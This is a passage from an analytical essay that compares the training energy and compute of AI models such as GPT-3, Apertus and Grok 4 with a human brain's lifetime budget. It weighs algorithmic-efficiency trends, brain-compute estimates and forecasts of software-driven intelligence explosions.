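GPT-3 and Olmo 3 32B used similar amounts of energy in pretraining, an estimated 1,287 MWh and 1,423 MWh. GPT-3 could continue a passage of text but often ignored instructions, whereas the reasoning version of Olmo 3 can work through math problems and write programs. Better chips explain part of the improvement in ability. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Morrison and colleagues used about 1.05 million H100-hours to train Olmo 3, which at typical speeds is two to four times as many FLOP for 11% more energy. Better methods and data explain the rest of the improvement.

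Another comparison holds the computation fixed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's 2025 open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3. It scores about 85% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, while GPT-3 scored 44%. Epoch AI uses the scores of OpenAI's models to estimate a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year, which is at the lower end of the table above. OpenAI's figures for chip-hours imply that training gpt-oss-20b used roughly 0.3 GWh, less than a quarter of GPT-3's energy.

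In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy retrained GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, in 24 hours on one server with eight H100 chips. Early in 2026 he reported reaching GPT-2's level in about three hours on the same kind of server. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip that Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies, the energy fell from about 250 kWh to about 30 kWh, or roughly 4-fold a year. None of this gain came from hardware, since the chips were the same.

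An online competition, the nanoGPT speedrun, shows faster progress on a smaller task. Competitors train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight H100s until it predicts unseen web text to a set accuracy, and the fastest run wins. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes about a year later, which cut the energy from about 8 kWh to 0.5 kWh. This 15-fold gain applies to a narrow task. Competitors optimize for a single target, some of their gains come from keeping the chips busier, and a technique that helps a tiny model may not help a large one.

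Developers can also save energy by continuing to train an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Xu and colleagues made Apertus 1.5 by training the two Apertus 1.0 models further. The larger model was trained on 2 trillion more tokens and the smaller on 4 trillion more, compared with 15 trillion each in the original pretraining. If energy is proportional to parameters times tokens, this stage used about 15% as much energy as the original pretraining, or about 0.7 GWh compared with 5 GWh. The new models scored higher than the old ones on nearly every benchmark and can also take in images and sound. But training Apertus 1.5 from scratch would require the energy for both stages.

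### Extrapolating to the energy of a human upbringing

If the energy for a fixed ability keeps falling, it will at some point reach the 3.5 MWh that a brain uses by age 20. With a starting energy E0, a target E1 and a yearly reduction factor r, the time this takes is:

t = ln(E0 ÷ E1) ÷ ln(r)

Training Apertus 1.0 took 5 GWh, about 1,430 times the human figure of 3.5 MWh. If better algorithms alone cut the energy needed for the same ability to a third each year, closing that gap would take ln(1,430) ÷ ln(3) = 7.26 ÷ 1.10 = 6.6 years. The table adds the other rates and shows how the time changes if chips also become 1.4 times as efficient each year.

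| Algorithmic progress per year | From 5 GWh, algorithms alone | From 5 GWh, with better chips | From Grok 4's 310 GWh, with better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.6 years | 5.1 years | 7.9 years |
| 6-fold | 4.1 years | 3.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 16-fold | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.8 years | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |

The first column is a testable prediction. Apertus 1.0 came out in September 2025, so someone should be able to match its scores with 3.5 MWh by the middle of 2027 at the fastest rate and by 2032 at the slowest. That much electricity would run a server with eight H100s for about two weeks.

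The formula assumes that r stays constant while the energy falls more than a thousandfold, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

### What distillation hides

DistilBERT, an early model trained by distillation on a larger model's output, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT and took only 3% as much computation to train, according to Epoch AI. Somebody still had to train BERT. Counting both runs, the small model took 103% of the computation. Figures for training energy usually include only the small model's own run, so they record a large gain in efficiency where part of the energy has only moved to another account. The full sum is:

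energy = student's training + generating the examples + a share of the teacher's training

The middle term can be large by itself. For Olmo 3 it slightly exceeded the energy of all the final runs.

Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, while Scher included them on purpose. Distilled models should be included when estimating how soon a small company could match today's best models, because the company may be able to distill from those models. An estimate of how efficiently a program can learn should also include the energy used to train the teacher model. Both rules are hard to apply because developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model.

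A child's share of the energy used to raise a teacher adds only about 3% to the child's total, but a model's teacher can add far more. If a model that took 310 GWh to train taught ten student models that used 5 GWh each, its training would add 31 GWh to each student's total.

### Smaller gains in smaller runs

Efficiency gains measured on very large runs may not apply to a run of 3.5 MWh. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. The 2024 estimate implied that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

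They attribute most of the difference to the switch from LSTMs, the standard language models before 2017, to transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. In their experiments it needed about 6 times less computation than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to the largest runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the changes they studied. On this account, the gain came from making runs larger after finding a few algorithms that work especially well at that scale, rather than from finding better algorithms every year.

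A 100-fold gain over 11 years is 1.5-fold a year, and a 3,360-fold gain over the same period is 2.1-fold a year. At these rates, the formula gives 10 to 17 years for better algorithms to bring Apertus's training energy down to 3.5 MWh, instead of 6.6 years. On today's hardware, 3.5 MWh is enough for roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is between the scale of the experiments and that of the largest runs in 2023.

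*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of the same idea. Let T be the training computation and A the quality of the algorithms. Ability is T × A while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, ability stays at T², and better algorithms don't raise it unless T also increases. If real progress resembled this even loosely, the energy needed for a fixed ability would eventually stop falling.

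But Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the runs they extrapolate to. They also did not test better data or post-training, which Epoch AI considers a large part of recent progress. Developers have had little reason to improve small runs, since the best models come from large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a lasting limit on computation, researchers would look for methods suited to small runs, as some university groups already do. The speedrun, where people looked for such methods, produced a 15-fold gain in a year.

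### Using up the easy gains

Tadepalli points out that researchers can make each discovery only once. They have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Further improvements take more work to find.

Past progress also depended on a fast-growing workforce. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, while efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year. His central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. At that rate, a 1,430-fold gain would take about 900 times as much research as the field has done to date.

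Companies cannot hire people on that scale, so the extrapolation assumes that AI systems will do much of the research. Tadepalli's simulations suggest they might. In about half of them, AI research speeds itself up without more chips or staff, and in the other half progress slows. His estimate of the gain per doubling is uncertain, ranging from about 1.4-fold to almost 6-fold.

### What the end point would be

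If the extrapolation holds and someone trains a model with Apertus 1.0's scores on 3.5 MWh, the training would use as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years. The model's abilities would differ from a 20-year-old's. It could write in hundreds of languages and recall far more facts than any person, but it could not see, cook or ride a bicycle, and it would probably need much more practice than a person to learn a new job.

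Nobody has trained a model with an adult's full range of abilities, so the energy it would first take is unknown. By the formula, each tenfold increase in this starting energy adds 2.1 years to the time needed to close the gap to a brain if training energy falls 3-fold a year, 1.3 years if it falls 6-fold and about seven months if it falls 60-fold. If the starting energy were 31,000 GWh, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4, closing the gap would take about 11 years at 3-fold a year with better chips, compared with 7.9 years for Grok 4.

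## What the gap says about room for better algorithms

The energy needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability keeps falling, and people who expect this to continue often cite the brain as evidence that it can. Their argument has three steps:

1. A brain learns a wide range of abilities on 20 W and a limited amount of computation.
2. A frontier training run uses far more of both.
3. Better learning methods are therefore possible, and they could cut what training needs by at least the difference.

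The first step of the argument is the safest. Billions of people have learned to talk, reason and work on about 3.5 MWh of brain energy each, so physics allows learning on that much energy. The conclusion is about algorithmic headroom, which is how much better learning methods alone could still reduce the computation or energy needed for a given ability. The energy ratio of 88,000 does not measure that headroom, because part of the ratio comes from hardware. Separating the effects of hardware and algorithms requires estimating how much computation a brain does.

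### How much computation a brain does

The usual estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP per second would let a computer do any mental task that a brain can do. He considered four methods:

- Count the signals that pass between neurons, and estimate how many FLOP a computer needs to imitate each one.
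- Take a part of the brain whose work software can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up its FLOP to the whole brain.
- Divide the brain's power by the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing one bit.
- Use the amount of information that travels between parts of the brain as a clue to how much computing they do.

He relies mainly on the first:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signal per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

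The third method gives an upper limit. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 J, so the brain's 20 W could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain's abilities, which may be more than is necessary. A better design might do the same tasks with fewer FLOP than the brain's methods would take. He also assumes that the computer has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create, and enough memory to keep its processors busy.

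### Splitting the energy gap in two

The energy ratio between a training run and a brain is the product of two other ratios:

energy ratio = ratio of FLOP × ratio of joules per FLOP

At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 800 times as many. Dividing the 310 GWh by those FLOP gives 2.2 × 10^−12 J each, compared with 2 × 10^−14 J for the brain, a factor of about 110. (The comparison with evolution gave about 500 because it used a rounder 10^26 FLOP for a run with the same energy.) Carlsmith's range allows very different splits:

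| Brain's FLOP per second | Brain's FLOP by age 20 | Grok 4's FLOP as a multiple | Grok 4's energy per FLOP as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 80,000 | 1 |
| 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 | 11 |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 800 | 110 |
| 10^16 | 6 × 10^24 | 80 | 1,100 |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 8 | 11,000 |

The last two columns multiply to roughly 88,000 in every row, so the energy figures fit all five rows equally well. Only the third column is about the learning method. In the first row, chips match neurons in energy per operation, and the learning method accounts for the whole gap. In the last row, hardware accounts for nearly all of the gap, and a perfect copy of the brain's algorithm would cut computation only eightfold. If the brain did more than about 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second, Grok 4's training would have used less computation than a person does, and the argument that there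 is room for better algorithms would no longer hold.

The Grok 4 figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is uncertain too. To do that much computation in Epoch AI's 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 57% of their rated 16-bit speed. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% for pretraining. At those speeds, the run would have done 1.3 to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the central estimate of 800 would fall to between 200 and 500.

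The split is also imprecise. Chips use much of their electricity to move data between memory and arithmetic circuits, whereas a brain stores data and computes in the same place. A learning method that moved less data would use less energy per FLOP, so some of the last column might also depend on the algorithm.

### Fewer words but more computation per word

Apertus 70B shows how the brain's advantage in data relates to its advantage in computation. With 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its pretraining took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, only ten times the central estimate for a brain. It read about 77,000 times as many words as a person meets by age 20, so its computation per word was nearly 8,000 times smaller:

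| | Brain to age 20, at 10^15 FLOP per second | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 146 million | 11 trillion |
| FLOP per word | 4 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^11 |
| Total FLOP | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 |

People may need few words partly because their brains do so much computation on each one, although the figure for the brain also covers seeing and moving. The small models in the BabyLM challenge fit this explanation. Training one of them takes about 1/400,000 of the computation that a brain, at the central estimate, does in the time a person takes to hear the same number of words.

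Learning from less data and learning with less computation are therefore separate goals. Human learning shows that much less data can be enough. It shows the same for computation only if the brain's computation is at or below the middle of Carlsmith's range.

### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Cotra's lifetime anchor is a guess at how much compute training would take. It multiplies Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second by the roughly 10^9 seconds from birth to adulthood, a generous 32 years, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. A 2022 Astral Codex Ten post explained why the total looked too low. GPT-3's training had already used about a third of it, so if human-level ability required no more than 10^24 FLOP, developers should have reached it by accident while building GPT-4.

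The estimates that Cotra trusted more assume that AI learns much less efficiently than a brain. She first compared natural systems with engineered ones and assumed that running a human-level model would take ten times as many FLOP per second as the brain, or 10^16. At 10 FLOP per parameter, such a model would have 10^15 parameters, thousands of times as many as GPT-3. She then used the measured relation between model size and training computation to estimate how much it would take to train this model.

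The answer depends on how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Someone learning to write a sentence can get feedback almost at once, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. For feedback within minutes, hours and years, her estimates were 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP, and she gave them a combined weight of 65%.

Her figures therefore imply that 2020 methods were between a million and a trillion times less efficient than a human upbringing. That would leave enormous room for better algorithms, but the calculation extends a trend measured on small models to a model far larger than any that existed then.

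Evidence since then has counted against the highest of these figures. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with predicting that progress would come from ever larger training runs, but finds that her biggest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed a 1.3-fold gain a year, based mostly on one study of image recognition, where the easy gains had already been made. Epoch AI's later data showed a 3-fold gain. When John Crox put the newer rates into a related model by the researcher Tom Davidson, its median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The error in the yearly rate mattered more than the 17 powers of ten between her lowest and highest anchors.

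### Yudkowsky's reply

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) answers Cotra and earlier forecasters in an imagined dialogue. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the retina to estimate that a brain does 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but human-level AI did not follow.

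Yudkowsky objects that brains and AI systems use resources too differently to predict one from the other. He points out that a brain runs on 20 W, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 W. He thinks the same inference about computation is no better, and seems better only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they burn food. The computation AI needs depends on how much its builders understand, which can't be learned by measuring the brain.

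This is an objection to predicting dates. On headroom itself, Yudkowsky is more confident than Cotra. He says that a builder who understood the problem could make a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer FLOP per second than the brain puts to good use, and gives several reasons:

- Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and make up for it by working in parallel. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking turns, but many slow ones cannot always imitate a fast one.
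- Exact arithmetic can imitate noisy arithmetic easily, while the reverse is difficult.
- The brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows for its computation, and evolution has had far less time to refine general intelligence than to refine neurons.

The first reason is sound in principle but applies weakly to present training runs, which also get their speed from running tens of thousands of chips in parallel. The third suggests that the brain's energy use per operation is far from perfect, but a brain with wasteful neurons could still run an efficient algorithm.

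Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that an AI could rewrite itself and overtake humanity within days only if it were many orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, in intelligence per dollar or per joule. He thinks the brain is already close to the physical limit, once one counts the energy needed to send signals reliably over distances. If he is right about that, hardware has little room to improve on the brain's efficiency, but how few operations general learning needs would still be an open question.

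### Byrnes's single graphics card

Byrnes (2025) gives the boldest estimate in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects engineers to write a brain-like learning algorithm, and guesses that human-level AI will need about one consumer gaming GPU, both to train from random parameters and to run at human speed. He also says training will take a thousandth of the computation that developers used on language models in 2022.

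GPT-4, which finished training that year, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 25,000 times less than Grok 4 used. On hardware as efficient as Grok 4's, this would take about 12 MWh, three or four times what a brain uses by age 20. A fast gaming card from 2022 does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so at full speed one card would need about eight years and a hundred cards would need a month.

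| Estimate of training computation | FLOP | Grok 4 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years at Carlsmith's low figure | 6 × 10^21 | 80,000 |
| Byrnes, starting from GPT-4 | 2 × 10^22 | 25,000 |
| 20 years at Carlsmith's central figure | 6 × 10^23 | 800 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^24 | 500 |
| Lifetime anchor with a tenfold penalty for AI | 10^25 | 50 |
| 20 years at Carlsmith's high figure | 6 × 10^25 | 8 |
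| Cotra's estimate for feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 0.0005 |

Byrnes says his number comes largely from his opinions about what the brain computes, and he does not defend it in the essay. He does argue that intelligence has a fairly simple core. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the whole design has to fit in a small genome. The same design produced farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savanna.

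One objection is that a simple core would be worth a fortune, so someone would presumably have found it by now if it existed. Byrnes replies that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and that suitcases got wheels much later than they could have. He admits that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare.

Byrnes's argument gives better support for the claim that the algorithm is short than for the claim that it takes little compute to run. Zador's rule for finding the best possible Go network is also short, but following it would take more compute than anyone has. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also finds no change of paradigm in AI as of 2026, and says that even the arrival of reasoning models was a smaller change than the one Yudkowsky expected. Byrnes can reply that he gave his new paradigm 5 to 25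 years, so it was not due by 2026.

### Models and people learn different things

A frontier model knows far more than any one person, so some of its extra computation goes toward that breadth. Training gpt-oss-20b, an open model that does well on the knowledge test MMLU, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, half the central estimate for a brain. The gap in computation may therefore already have closed for exam knowledge, although OpenAI may have used output from larger models, whose computation this figure leaves out. People also have many skills that models lack. Nobody knows how to measure these differences in FLOP, so accounting for them could raise or lower the factor of 800.

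Go offers the fairest comparison available, because the human and the AI learn the same game. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated in 2018 that AlphaGo Zero's training took roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If Lee Sedol's brain does 10^15 FLOP per second, the central estimate, it did about the same amount of computation in 50,000 hours of practice. AlphaGo Zero's long training run used 220 to 1,090 times as much energy as his practice, so on that estimate hardware explains almost all of the gap. AlphaGo Zero also became much stronger than Lee. The comparison gives no sign of a large algorithmic gap unless the brain does much less than 10^15 FLOP per second.

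### Innate structure as a hidden cost

A newborn's brain starts with innate structure, so the lifetime figure may be too low for a learner that starts from random parameters. But engineers would have to find a good starting point only once. Every later training run could begin from it, just as every child begins with innate structure, and use less energy. Innate structure therefore counts toward the energy used in development, and it does not show that there is no room for better algorithms.

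### Whether the algorithm needs a brain to run on

The brain's method might be efficient only on a brain. Carlsmith's FLOP figures assume plentiful memory, but in practice memory often runs out first. He cites Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapse strengths. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program recomputed the connections at every time step. Storing 10,000 terabytes would take the memory of 125,000 H100 chips, which would draw nearly 90 MW at full power, over four million times what the brain uses.

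Byrnes thinks most of that storage is unnecessary. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates that a brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, although it has about 100 trillion synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on one gaming card. Because 10,000 terabytes is 800,000 times larger, the answer to the hardware objection depends largely on how much a brain stores. The psychologist Thomas Landauer's tests of what people remember gave a lower figure than Byrnes's, while the physical capacity of synapses is thousands of times higher than Byrnes's estimate.

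A commenter under the same post suggests another way hardware shapes the algorithm. In their view, language models and the brain's language areas do nearly the same computation, but the brain uses a large network with few connections active at once, while a language model uses a compact one in which every parameter is always active. The compact network needs less memory, which is expensive on chips, but uses more energy. Byrnes replied that many researchers would dispute that the two compute the same thing. If the commenter is right, some of the brain's energy saving would be available only on hardware with very cheap memory. Developers already get part of that saving from models that activate only some of their parameters for each token.

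### Runs that have passed the anchor

GPT-4's training used about 20 times the lifetime anchor and Grok 4's about 500 times, yet neither model can do everything an adult can. One explanation is that current learning methods are worse than the brain's, as people who think there is room for better algorithms claim. The other is that the anchor is too low, because the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP per second or because innate structure accounts for much of what adults can do.

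We can't decide between them from scores alone. Carlsmith's second method is more useful because it compares software with a part of the brain that does a similar job. He takes the estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range is not much too low. Some models of neurons in the retina give higher numbers, but he gives them even less weight. On this evidence, a modest gap in learning methods is more likely than none, at least for abilities that models still lack. We get a gap of 80,000 only by using the lowest figure in his range.

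### How far software alone could go

The amount of room for better algorithms matters most in the debate over whether AI could improve itself quickly without more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that it could in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If AI systems did all the research on AI, doubling their efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling would arrive sooner than the last if twice the research more than doubled efficiency again, but progress would slow if it yielded less than a doubling. Tadepalli's estimate of a 2.1-fold gain per doubling of research is barely above the twofold threshold.

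Such a process would stop when the algorithms could improve no further. To estimate this limit, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use human learning as a reference point and then ask how much further the best possible methods could go. The effective computation behind AI, counting both chips and better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a self-accelerating period would fit more than three years of progress at that rate into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

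Dividing the gap between Grok 4 and a brain by the same rate shows how much of this the brain can support:

| Brain's FLOP per second | Headroom down to the brain's computation | Years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 8-fold | 0.9 |
| 10^15 | 800-fold | 2.9 |
| 10^13 | 80,000-fold | 4.9 |

Developers have also used some of this room since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. At a threefold gain a year, about 200-fold of the 800-fold would remain in October 2026. At the central estimate, the brain is therefore evidence that about three years of progress from software alone is possible, but ten years would require algorithms far more efficient than the brain's.

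Larger projections depend on algorithms that learn more efficiently than the brain. Davidson and Houlden quote the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a million-fold gain might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and much more capably. A million-fold gain from Grok 4 would make training over 1,000 times as efficient as the brain, assuming the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Yudkowsky's arguments about speed and precision are reasons to think this is possible, but no learner has ever done it, so there is no existence proof like the one the brain provides for its own efficiency.

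A critic commenting on the LessWrong version of the paper cited this estimate of how far human learning is from the best possible methods as an example of a number with much less support than the 40 pages of modeling suggest. The brain figure has the same problem to a lesser degree. It relies on a count of synapses, a guess at how much computation each signal represents, and an assumption that people and models learn comparable things. Neuroscientists can directly check only the synapse count.
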